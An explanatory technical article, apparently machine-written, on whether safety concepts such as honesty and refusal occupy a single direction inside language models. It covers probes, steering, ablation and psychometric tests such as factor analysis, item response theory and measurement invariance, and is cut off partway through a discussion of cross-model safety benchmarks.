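# Are safety concepts inside language models one-dimensional?

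## What it would mean for a safety concept to be one direction

A safety concept is a property, such as honesty, refusal, harmfulness or toxicity, that people want to detect or change in a large language model. Language models compute with long lists of numbers, and many researchers look for safety concepts in those lists. Usually they look for a single direction, which is a fixed pattern of numbers that grows stronger as the text becomes, say, more honest or more toxic. With such a direction, a monitor could measure how much of the pattern is present, and an engineer could add more of it to change the model's behavior. Finding one would not settle whether honesty is one thing inside the model, and people who believe it is can mean quite different things by that.

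### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The list of numbers that it holds at a given layer and token is an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running activation in a transformer as a "residual stream". The stream begins as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. Each layer takes weighted sums of the stream as its input and adds its output back in, so at any depth

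h = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Single entries have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, and the model would behave exactly as before. This is why researchers study directions instead of individual entries. A direction d is a list of the same length as h, scaled to length 1, and the score of an activation along it is the dot product d·h = d₁h₁ + d₂h₂ + …

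### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose that an activation had only two entries, and that four texts produced these values:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Dishonest, plain style | (1, 1) |
| Honest, plain style | (5, 1) |
| Dishonest, formal style | (7, 7) |
| Honest, formal style | (11, 7) |

In this invented model honesty adds (4, 0) and formality adds (6, 6).

The simplest way to find the honesty direction is to subtract the mean activation of the dishonest texts from that of the honest ones, which gives (8, 4) − (4, 4) = (4, 0). Scaled to length 1, this is (1, 0), the difference-in-means direction. Along it the honest texts score 5 and 11, and the dishonest ones 1 and 7. The usual measure of how well scores separate two groups is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here the honest text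 scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. The exception is the plain honest text (5), which scores below the formal dishonest one (7).

A linear probe does better. It is a classifier that computes w·h + b, with weights w and an offset b learned from labelled examples. With w = (1, −1) and b = −2, the weights cancel out formality, so both honest texts score +2 and both dishonest ones −2, which gives an AUROC of 1. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used much the same example to explain a weakness of logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe. When another feature's direction is not perpendicular to the concept's, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the concept's direction to avoid interference. They proposed the difference in means θ as a better estimate of the concept's direction. For classification alone, they would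 tilt θ deliberately, scoring texts by θᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of h vary together within each group.

High accuracy can also mislead because a probe may memorise which words go with which label. Researchers therefore also train probes on randomly assigned labels, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. If a probe does well on the random labels too, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the concept.

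Steering means adding a multiple of some vector v to the activations while the model generates text:

h′ = h + αv

With v = (1, 0) and α = 4, the plain dishonest text moves from (1, 1) to (5, 1), the position of the plain honest text. Pushing it along the probe's weights instead, by adding (2, −2), moves it to (3, −1), which the probe scores at +2, as honest as any text in the table. But (2, −2) equals (4, 0) minus a third of (6, 6), so this push also makes the text less formal than the plain texts.

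Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction d:

h′ = h − (d·h)d

Ablating d = (1, 0) moves both plain texts to (0, 1) and both formal texts to (0, 7), so nothing distinguishes the honest texts from the dishonest ones. Ablating along the probe's weights instead leaves the dishonest texts unchanged and moves the honest ones to (3, 3) and (9, 9). A new probe that adds the two entries together would still get three of the four pairings right. Even though honesty is a single vector by construction in this example, the best direction for reading it is 45 degrees from the best direction for changing it.

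### From a hypothesis to one vector per concept

The claim that real models resemble this toy goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. It grew out of work on word embeddings, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the hypothesis the form that most later work cites. Features of the input correspond to directions, and an activation is their weighted sum,

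h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. They also argued that a network can hold more features than it has dimensions, by giving them nearly perpendicular directions and tolerating some interference. Some mixing of the kind seen between honesty and formality is therefore to be expected in a real model.

The linear representation hypothesis has become popular faster than researchers have tested it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and a substantial share of the work they classified assumes the hypothesis to justify a method. The strong form, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, is false because some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.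 The weak form, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute. Lee, Canby and colleagues want researchers to tie each claim to a specific model, location in that model, definition of the feature and dataset.

Whether a concept appears linear can depend on how it is defined. In a network trained on records of Othello games, linear probes for black versus white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my disc" versus "your disc" reached 99%. The word "linear" is also ambiguous. As *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out, it can mean that a feature occupies one dimension, or that features add and scale as vectors do, and a two-dimensional feature could meet the second condition without the first.

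Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, turned the idea into a procedure for safety work. They gave a model paired inputs that differ in the concept, such as an instruction to answer honestly and another to answer dishonestly, and recorded the activations. They then computed the first principal component of the differences within pairs, which is the single direction along which those differences vary most. The dot product of this "reading vector" with any new activation gives a score for the concept. Sets of 5 to 128 examples were typically enough. They applied the approach to honesty, power-seeking, emotion, harmlessness and several other concepts, and also used vectors of this kind to steer the model.

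The recipe gives a separate vector for each concept at each layer. *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations* (Golechha and Dao, 2024) applied it to a 32-layer model and obtained 32 vectors, which were similar between neighbouring layers. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes comparing mean activations with and without a concept as a simple and powerful way to find safety-related directions. The best-known result of this approach is a single direction for refusal.

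A difference of means is always a single vector, and so is a first principal component, so finding one doesn't show that a concept is one-dimensional. Either method would return one vector even if honesty consisted of five unrelated things.

### Three claims under one name

"Honesty is one-dimensional" can mean any of the following:

- (a) Across models, scores on different honesty tests rise and fall together, so that one number per model sums them up. (Factor analysis, a statistical method from psychology, tests claims of this sort.)
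- (b) Inside one model, one direction suffices to read honesty. The score along it separates honest from dishonest cases in every kind of text, and the rest of the activation adds nothing useful.
- (c) Inside one model, one direction suffices to change the behaviour. Adding a multiple of it makes answers more honest in every kind of text.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three meanings of "linear representation". Claims (b) and (c) are close to two of them, which the paper calls measurement and intervention. The third is that the vectors for any two words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", differ along the same line. Claim (a), by contrast, is about a population of models and can be tested without access to their activations.

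Park and colleagues proved that the measuring vector and the intervening vector are related but in general distinct. The vector added to change a concept must have a positive dot product with that concept's measuring vector, and a zero dot product with the measuring vector of any concept that can vary independently. In the toy example, (4, 0) meets both conditions because its dot product is 4 with the honesty measuring vector (1, −1) and 0 with the formality measuring vector (0, 1). The two vectors coincide only under a specially chosen way of measuring angles. The proof covers a model's last layer, but Lee, Canby and colleagues note that probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers.

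Three invented models show that some of these claims can be true while others are false. Each model answers questions about facts and about itself, and each activation again has two entries.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, about facts | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Dishonest, about facts | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Honest, about itself | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
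| Dishonest, about itself | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

In Model 1, later layers produce an honest answer about facts when the first entry is positive and about the model itself when it is negative. They get the topic from elsewhere in the residual stream. The honest and dishonest activations are the same two points, so every direction has an AUROC of 0.5, counting ties as half. Adding (2, 0) turns the lie about facts into an honest answer, but it also turns the honest self-description into a lie. Claims (b) and (c) both fail, but (a) can still hold. Suppose Model 1 belongs to a family of four models that score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a test of factual honesty and 48, 61, 69 and 82 on a test of honesty about themselves, because each had better training than the last. The correlation between the two sets of scores is above 0.99, so (a) holds.

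Model 2 works the same way, except that an early layer also writes the verdict "honest" or "dishonest" into the second entry, where no later layer uses it. A probe on that entry classifies perfectly, so (b) holds. Changing the second entry does nothing, and changing the first still helps on one topic and harms on the other, so (c) fails. If the second set of test scores in this family is 61, 82, 48, 69, the correlation drops to about −0.1 and (a) fails as well.

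Model 3 gives honest answers whenever its two entries have the same sign. Every direction again has an AUROC of 0.5. But adding (3, 3) makes both entries positive in all four cases, so every answer is honest. So (c) holds without (b) and, with the same shuffled test scores, without (a) too.

### Reading and steering in real models

These are extreme cases, but the gap between (b) and (c) also turns up in measurements. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four families of models. To a first approximation, they showed, adding v changes the probability of the words that express a concept by

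σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv)

Here p is the model's current probability for each possible next word, σₚ is a standard deviation weighted by p, r marks the words that express the concept, and J records how small changes in the activation alter the model's raw scores for each of those possible next words. The first factor measures how much the push disturbs the output. The second is largest when the concept's words are plausible but not certain. The third measures whether the push favours those words over others.

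The first factor was very selective. At the median, output was sensitive to an effective 23 to 47 directions depending on the model, around 1% of the dimensions, and these directions changed with the context. On this factor, probe directions scored only 37.6% above random directions, while difference-in-means directions scored 90.4% above. Where the third factor was low, a vector could even suppress the concept it was meant to promote. When Shafran and Geva restricted probe training to the sensitive directions, median steering performance rose by 17% to 118% across models, while detection accuracy fell by 3%. Directions that detect a concept almost equally well can therefore differ greatly in how well they steer it. The measure counts particular words, which suits place names better than honesty, so the exact figures may not carry over to safety concepts.

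A probe can find a direction that encodes a concept without showing whether that direction affects the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues that only intervention can show which features drive behaviour, and that the geometry of the probe's weights cannot. Adding a direction and ablating it can also test different things. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding one direction reliably switched the language in which models wrote, but ablating it did not completely erase language identity. The direction was therefore sufficient to change the language, but it did not hold all the information about language.

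Zou and colleagues warned that a direction that detects a concept well may not control it. They separated four kinds of evidence: correlation with the concept, such as a high AUROC; the effect of stimulating or suppressing the direction; the performance lost when it is removed; and the performance recovered when it is put back.

### What rests on a single honesty score

A company might run one probe on its model to get one honesty score per answer. To use that score as an alarm, it needs (b) to hold for the texts its users will write. In the four-text example, if the alarm used the difference-in-means direction, a threshold high enough to catch the formal lie, which scores 7, would also flag the plain honest answer, which scores 5. This error is systematic, so collecting more plain and formal texts in the same proportions would not remove it.

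If the company then steers along the probe's direction to make the model more honest, it needs (c). With Model 2, the probe's score would rise but the answers wouldn't change, so anyone who checked only the score would wrongly conclude that the steering had worked. With Model 3, the probes would fail, and the company would probably give up on controlling the concept even though one vector could have done it.

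A single score can hide differences between models. Suppose honesty has two parts, not inventing facts and admitting one's own mistakes, and one model scores 0.9 and 0.3 on them while its successor scores 0.6 and 0.6. Both models average 0.6, so the average doesn't show that the newer one invents more facts. If (a) held, such trade-offs would be rare and the average would lose little information. The comparison also assumes that 0.6 means the same thing in both models. Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance, and neither a good probe nor a good steering vector can guarantee it.

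## How psychometrics tests for one dimension and for sameness across groups

Psychologists cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they infer them from answers to test questions. For over a century, researchers in psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement, have studied whether such answers all reflect one underlying quantity and whether a given score means the same thing in different groups of people. They have formal tests for both, but they designed them for exams and questionnaires, so applying them to a language model's activations takes some care.

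### The one-factor model

A factor is an unobserved quantity that makes several measurements rise and fall together. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the simplest model, with one factor ξ behind every item of a test, as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on item i, and ξ might be honesty. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the score depends on ξ, the intercept αᵢ is the expected score when ξ is zero, and εᵢ is noise specific to that item. Among test-takers with the same ξ, a high score on one item therefore doesn't help predict the score on another, which psychometricians call local independence. So "one-dimensional" means precisely that one number accounts for everything the items have in common, however noisy each item is.

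If every score has variance 1, the one-factor model implies that items i and j correlate at λᵢλⱼ. Suppose that many language models take four honesty tests and that all six correlations between the tests are 0.5. A loading of about 0.71 on each test reproduces all six, so one factor is enough. Now suppose that tests 1 and 2 are about facts and tests 3 and 4 are about admitting mistakes, with correlations of 0.8 within each pair and 0.2 between the pairs. One factor can't produce this pattern. Under the one-factor model, the correlation of tests 1 and 2 times that of tests 3 and 4 must equal the correlation of tests 1 and 3 times that of tests 2 and 4, because both products equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄. Here the first product is 0.64 and the second is 0.04.

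This check needs at least four measurements. Three tests have three correlations and three loadings, so some set of loadings will nearly always fit. A researcher with only two or three honesty probes therefore can't use the correlations between them to test whether they all reflect one factor.

The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix give a quicker summary. Each is the variance along one principal component, and together they add up to the number of measurements.

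| | Eigenvalues | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| All correlations 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 62.5% |
| Two pairs, 0.8 within and 0.2 between | 2.2, 1.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 55% |

The first component explains more than half of the variance in both cases, so a large first component is weak evidence for one dimension. The second eigenvalue distinguishes the two cases.

### How many factors, and which

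Even unrelated measurements have unequal eigenvalues in a finite sample, so researchers need to know how large an eigenvalue chance alone would produce. They usually estimate this with parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a typical version, in which the researcher simulates 500 datasets of pure noise, each the same size as the real one. Starting with the largest eigenvalue, the researcher keeps factors until a real eigenvalue fails to exceed the 95th percentile of the noise eigenvalues of the same rank. With 100 test-takers and four unrelated tests, the second eigenvalue rarely exceeds about 1.2. The second eigenvalue of 1.4 in the two-pair example would therefore count as a second factor, while the 0.5 in the other example would not.

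Another version shuffles each column of the real data instead of simulating noise. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) explains that a very strong factor can hide weaker ones from parallel analysis. This affects both versions, and it matters for activations because a few directions often carry most of the variance.

A close relative of parallel analysis has already reached the residual stream, in work on arithmetic. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) removes the directions that a set of probes uses and asks whether anything but noise is left. If the remainder were noise with variance σ² in every one of d dimensions, N examples would give eigenvalues up to about

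σ²(1 + √(d/N))²

An eigenvalue above this limit means the activations contain structure the probes miss. The paper does not interpret the eigenvalues of the full activation space because there were only 0.7 to 2.4 examples per dimension. The formula implies that, at those ratios, the strongest direction in pure noise would appear to have 2.7 to 4.8 times its true variance. Counting dimensions in raw activations can therefore take far more examples than finding a reading vector.

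Parallel analysis estimates how many factors there are. Exploratory factor analysis then estimates the loadings without assigning items to factors in advance, but it can't determine them uniquely. The two-pair example has at least two solutions that reproduce every correlation. In one, factual honesty and admitting mistakes are separate factors that correlate at 0.25, and each test has a loading of 0.89 on its own factor. In the other, all four tests have a loading of 0.71 on general honesty, and a second factor has loadings of 0.55 for one pair and −0.55 for the other. One researcher could therefore report two kinds of honesty and another a general honesty factor, and both would fit the data equally well.

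In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which items belong to which factor, then measures how well the model fits. Two common measures of fit are the CFI and the RMSEA. The CFI compares the model with one in which all items are unrelated, and should be about 0.95 or higher. The RMSEA measures misfit and should be close to zero. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports an RMSEA of 0.32 for a one-factor model of eight safety benchmarks, a very poor fit. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies confirmatory factor analysis to single pass-or-fail items, and compares a model that groups them by type of request with one that groups them by type of harm.

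### Pass-or-fail items and items that treat groups differently

A straight line fits pass-or-fail answers badly because probabilities cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. Item response theory replaces it with an S-shaped curve. In the two-parameter model, a test-taker of ability θ passes an item with probability

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which half of the test-takers pass. The discrimination a corresponds to the loading. If ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance of passing is 73% when a = 1 and 88% when a = 2. Local independence applies here too, so θ should account for everything the answers have in common.

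Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when test-takers of equal ability have different chances of passing an item because they belong to different groups. Suppose an item has a = 1 and a difficulty of 0 in English but 1 in Swahili. A test-taker with an ability of 0.5 then passes 62% of the time in English and 38% of the time in Swahili. A gap between two groups' average scores is not by itself DIF, because one group may be more able. The Mantel–Haenszel test therefore sorts test-takers into bands by total score and checks whether the odds of passing the item depend on group within each band.

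This comparison can't detect a change that affects every item equally. If every item became one unit harder in Swahili, the results would look the same as if everyone tested in Swahili had one unit less ability. To tell these apart, researchers need some items, called anchors, that they have independent reason to believe are equally hard for both groups.

### Whether the factor is really honesty

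A factor model can fit the data well without showing what the factor measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor behind language models' benchmark scores was largely a proxy for their size. Training can also create a spurious factor. If a model learns to agree with every socially desirable statement, its answers on any questionnaire will be highly correlated. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, calls the resulting single dimension "factorial collapse".

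Construct validity is the justification for treating a score as a measure of a particular attribute, or construct. Lin draws on a strict definition that the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed in 2004, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the thing tested and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. A probe that responds to formal language would fail the second condition as a measure of honesty, even if the honest texts in its training data happened to be formal.

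A more practical test is to measure several constructs by several methods. Scores for the same construct should agree across methods (convergent validity), and scores for different constructs should not agree too much (discriminant validity). According to Mechanistic Validity, a website that applies measurement theory to interpretability research, correlations should be highest for one construct measured by two methods, lower for two constructs measured by one method, and lowest for different constructs measured by different methods. For example, honesty and toxicity probes could each be trained once on stories and once on instructions. If the two honesty probes correlate at 0.3 but the honesty and toxicity probes trained on stories correlate at 0.6, the scores depend more on the kind of training text than on the concept.

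### Who takes the test

A factor analysis needs a table with test-takers as rows and items as columns. In human psychology, the rows are people. In research on language models, the rows can be several different things, and the meaning of a factor depends on which one is used.

| Test-takers | Items | What a single factor would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Many models | Questions or whole benchmarks | Models that do better on one also do better on the others |
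| Many texts, read by one model | Scores of several probes | One quantity inside that model accounts for what the probes share |
| Many personas, played by one model | Answers or probe scores | Personas differ along one line |

A factor in the first row supports only the claim that test scores rise and fall together across models. Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that a factor that describes differences between people need not describe anything inside one person. Model 1 in the previous section is an example, since the two honesty scores rose together across the models in its family even though no single direction inside it worked for both topics.

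*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) finds one dominant factor in many models' responses to harmful prompts. From this pattern across models, it concludes that each model refuses different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. The paper also cites interpretability work on refusal in support, and the conclusion may be true. But separate mechanisms for refusing weapons and fraud requests would produce the same factor if developers who trained their models carefully on one also trained them carefully on the other.

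*Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) comes closest to psychometrics inside a model. It uses questionnaire answers from 272 Taiwanese students, with scores on 16 scales such as empathic concern and loneliness. For one analysis, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each scale and checked whether the cosines between directions resembled the correlations between scales among the students. The two patterns correlated at 0.66 in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 14B, but at only 0.13 in the base version.

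The other analysis used the students as test-takers. The model read one student's answers to one questionnaire, and probes on its activations predicted that student's answers to the others. The correlations between these predictions matched the human pattern at 0.84 in the instruction-tuned model and 0.82 in the base model. So the base model seems to have the human structure in this analysis but not in the first. Part of the match in this analysis comes from the method, since the probes learned from the students' own answers. A control with synthetic data also showed that this kind of probe can exaggerate correlations. Hsu and colleagues do not claim that the directions they found produce the model's answers.

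In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) studied 385 directions from one model for traits such as cowardly versus brave. Two principal components, which they interpret as social warmth and intellectual competence, capture much of the variation. They correlated the directions across the 3,584 entries of the activation, so the entries take the place of test-takers. But the entries are not a sample from any population, and rotating the activation space would replace them with different ones, so the result describes geometry and is not a factor analysis in the usual sense. The match with human ratings also depended on how the directions were extracted. On 220 traits, it was 0.775 when the prompts named fictional characters and 0.635 when they didn't.

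Very few published studies otherwise apply factor analysis to activations. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) examines whether the Big Five personality traits are independent factors inside a model or variations on one shared structure, but does not fit a factor model. For honesty, refusal or toxicity, no published study appears to have scored many texts with four or more probes and tested whether one factor is enough to explain the scores. Nearly all the direct evidence on these concepts comes from geometry and interventions.

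### When a cosine is a correlation

Researchers usually compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. A factor analysis would instead use the correlation between the probes' scores. These measures can differ greatly.

Let probe A score an activation h as w_Aᵀh and probe B as w_Bᵀh. (Constant offsets don't affect correlations.) Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations over all the texts. The covariance of the two scores is then w_AᵀΣw_B, and their variances are w_AᵀΣw_A and w_BᵀΣw_B. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

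correlation = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) call this quantity the Mahalanobis cosine similarity in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. It equals the plain cosine if the activations vary equally in all directions.

Real activations are far from that. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated entries with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes seem nearly opposite. But the covariance of their scores is 100 − 9 = 91 and each variance is 100 + 9 = 109, so the scores correlate at 91/109, or about 0.83, because the weights differ only on the second entry, which hardly varies.

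Ying and colleagues found the same thing at full scale. Their activations had 8,192 entries but fewer than 100 effective dimensions, and the plain cosine was close to zero even for some pairs of probes that worked almost perfectly on each other's data. The Mahalanobis cosine predicted this transfer much better. They leave a theoretical explanation to later work, but the derivation gives part of one, since AUROC also depends only on scores.

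So a low plain cosine is poor evidence that two concepts are separate. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes for six aspects of what it calls metacognition in five models. It took the near-zero cosines between the probes (mean below 0.06 in every model) as confirmation that the six aspects are structurally independent. But in the same data, one component accounted for 68% to 97% of the variance in the differences between mean activations, and the paper attributes this component to a general signal that someone had modified the prompt. The six probes may still measure six different things, but only the correlations between their scores could show that.

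Correlated scores can also mislead, because a shared label is enough to produce a correlation. Suppose two probes each give harmless texts an average score of 0 and harmful texts an average of 3, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and their scores are unrelated within each class. In a dataset with equal numbers of harmless and harmful texts, the difference between the classes adds 2.25 to each probe's variance and to their covariance, so the correlation is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. The scores satisfy local independence once the label is known, so a one-factor model would fit any number of such probes, and its factor would be the label that the researcher assigned.

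Correlations within each class are therefore also informative. If two probes score the same harmful texts as the most harmful, they share something beyond the label, although it could be the length of the text. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, used this idea to compare image-recognition networks with the visual cortex of monkeys. They found the best axis for separating two classes of image in each system, then correlated the scores image by image within each class. The correlation was about 0.57 between two monkeys and averaged about 0.29 between networks and monkeys. It was lower for networks that classified images more accurately, so high accuracy on the same labels did not make the scores alike.

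### Noise in a direction

An estimated direction is the true direction plus noise from the particular texts that went into it. When two estimates come from separate texts, their noise contributes nothing to their dot product on average, but it makes both vectors longer, so the cosine between them shrinks. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the classical formula for the same effect on correlations, and it holds approximately for cosines:

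observed value = true value × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the agreement between two independent estimates of the same thing, and researchers usually estimate it by splitting the data in half. Suppose an honesty direction and a harmlessness direction have a cosine of 0.5, and repeated estimates of each direction have a cosine of only 0.7 with each other. The corrected cosine is 0.5/√(0.7 × 0.7), or about 0.71. This assumes that each repeated estimate used as much data as the original directions. If the 0.7 came from half-samples and the 0.5 from full samples, the full-sample reliability would be 2 × 0.7/(1 + 0.7), or about 0.82, and the corrected cosine about 0.61.

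Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, worked out what agreement to expect between two halves of a dataset for a difference-in-means direction:

expected cosine ≈ 1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = ns²/d

Here n is the number of texts per class, d the number of dimensions, and s the distance between the class means divided by the standard deviation of a single entry within a class. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts gave values from 0.978 to 0.994, depending on the layer. Against such a baseline, a cosine of 0.96 could reflect a real difference, but with less data or a subtler concept it could be noise alone. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies this logic to the directions for two kinds of diagnostic error, using split-half agreement instead of 1 as the ceiling.

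In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) measured reliability on the largest scale so far. They had language models write 1,000 pairs of matched stories for each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as truthfulness and lying. They then computed difference-in-means vectors from models with 8 to 9 billion parameters.

| Stories on each side | Median AUROC on new stories | Cosine between independent estimates |
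|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

With eight stories, the vectors classified well but pointed in quite different directions, so a good AUROC doesn't show that a direction is stable. The improvement in the last column matches the prediction from the theory of noise. Cosines of 0.39 to 0.47 mean that the noise has 1.1 to 1.6 times the squared length of the signal. Using sixteen times as many stories should divide that ratio by sixteen, which gives cosines of 0.91 to 0.93.

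Vectors from two halves of the full set, with 500 stories on each side, agreed at 0.994 to 0.995. But two language models each wrote half of the stories, and the vectors from these two sources agreed at only about 0.87. Noise can't explain that gap, because the sample sizes are the same. The direction depends partly on which model wrote the stories, even though each vector classified the other source's stories almost perfectly.

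Some safety concepts were among the least reliable. Truthfulness versus lying and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization were both among the slowest 5% of pairs to converge in every model that Scherbakov and colleagues checked. Pairs whose two sides used similar words generally converged more slowly. Honesty may therefore need more stories than formality does.

### Three levels of sameness

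Even a reliable score may relate to its construct differently in different groups. Under William Meredith's 1993 definition of measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues use, test-takers with the same value of the factor must have the same distribution of scores in every group. Researchers usually test this in steps, fitting the factor model to all groups at once and forcing more of its parameters to be equal across groups each time. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) describes the standard sequence for questionnaires, and each step has a rough counterpart for a probe.

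| Level | What must be equal in a factor model | Counterpart for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factors | The same components make up the concept |
| Metric | Loadings as well | The same direction works, and the score responds equally strongly |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | The same threshold works |

Metric invariance allows researchers to compare relationships between constructs across groups. They need scalar invariance to compare average scores, such as the average honesty scores of a new model and its predecessor.

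*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) reports such a test on questionnaire answers that a language model simulated for men and women. The CFI was 0.954 when only the factor structure had to match and 0.953 when the loadings also had to be equal, so those two levels held. It dropped to 0.932 when the intercepts had to be equal too. Many researchers treat a drop of more than 0.01 as a warning, and the paper finds only limited evidence for this last level, called scalar invariance.

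A simpler check is to compare the loadings from separate analyses. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) took 73 to 89 variants of each of three base models, produced by prompting or further training, and ran a factor analysis on the behaviour of each set. It then computed the cosine between the loadings of corresponding factors, called Tucker's congruence coefficient. By convention, two factors count as the same if the coefficient is 0.85 or more. All three factors reached at least 0.92 in every model. This is evidence that the loadings are similar, but it does not test the intercepts.

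A failure of scalar invariance is easy to overlook in a probe. Suppose that a probe's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with mean 0 for harmless texts and mean 3 for harmful texts, and that an alarm goes off above 1.5. The alarm catches 93% of harmful texts. If every score is lower by 1 in another language, the same alarm catches only 69%. The AUROC is 0.98 in both languages because the shift doesn't change the order of the scores. If the scores were higher by 1 instead, the alarm would go off for 31% of harmless texts.

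Metric invariance would fail if, for example, the scores of harmful texts averaged only 1.5 in the second language while harmless texts stayed at 0. The alarm would then catch half of the harmful texts, and the AUROC would fall to about 0.86. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would raise detection to 77% but would also cause false alarms on 23% of harmless texts. In Varshney's simulations of both kinds of failure, a pure shift left the AUROC unchanged while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost when the signal weakened.

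If a probe's scores drop by 1 in Swahili, the probe may be scoring Swahili differently, or the Swahili texts may simply be less harmful. Telling these apart requires labelled texts of known harmfulness, which serve the same purpose as anchor items in a test for differential item functioning (DIF).

No published study appears to have run the full sequence of configural, metric and scalar tests on a safety probe. Mechanistic Validity calls such testing a substantial undertaking for interpretability methods and suggests instead running the same measurement on an untrained copy of each model and comparing only the gains over that baseline. This corrects for different starting points but not for different loadings. Researchers usually publish a cosine between directions or the AUROC of an unchanged probe on new data, neither of which tests the threshold.

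## Do safety scores across models vary along one dimension?

If safety were a single quantity, a model that did well on one safety test would tend to do well on all of them, and a leaderboard could rank models by one number. Three studies from 2026 used factor analysis and item response theory (IRT) to test this across many models. One found mostly a single dimension, while the other two found that one dimension was not enough. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the test questions, the models tested and the standard for counting dimensions.

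### Three results

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* uses MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages that covers 18 kinds of harm. The researchers sent every request ten times to 61 configurations, each a language model with particular settings for how randomly it picks its words. Another model judged whether each response was safe. The researchers required the largest eigenvalue to be more than 3 times the second to treat safety as one dimension, and the ratio was 7.37. On another benchmark, XSafety, 53 of the configurations gave a ratio of 3.31, which the researchers call borderline. They conclude overall that safety is "primarily unidimensional".

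*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* uses data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. The researchers considered four of its datasets but kept only HarmBench, because nearly every model passed nearly every item on the other three. On HarmBench, 81 models passed 67% of the time on average. Its 398 usable items are 199 direct harmful requests, 99 harmful requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

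The researchers fitted IRT models to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the rest. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting a 67% chance of passing would score about 0.63. The best one-dimensional model scored 0.322, and a model with a separate dimension for each of the three types of request scored 0.258. For a typical response, this raises the probability given to the actual outcome from about 72% to 77%. The three-dimensional model predicted better in all five random splits of the data.

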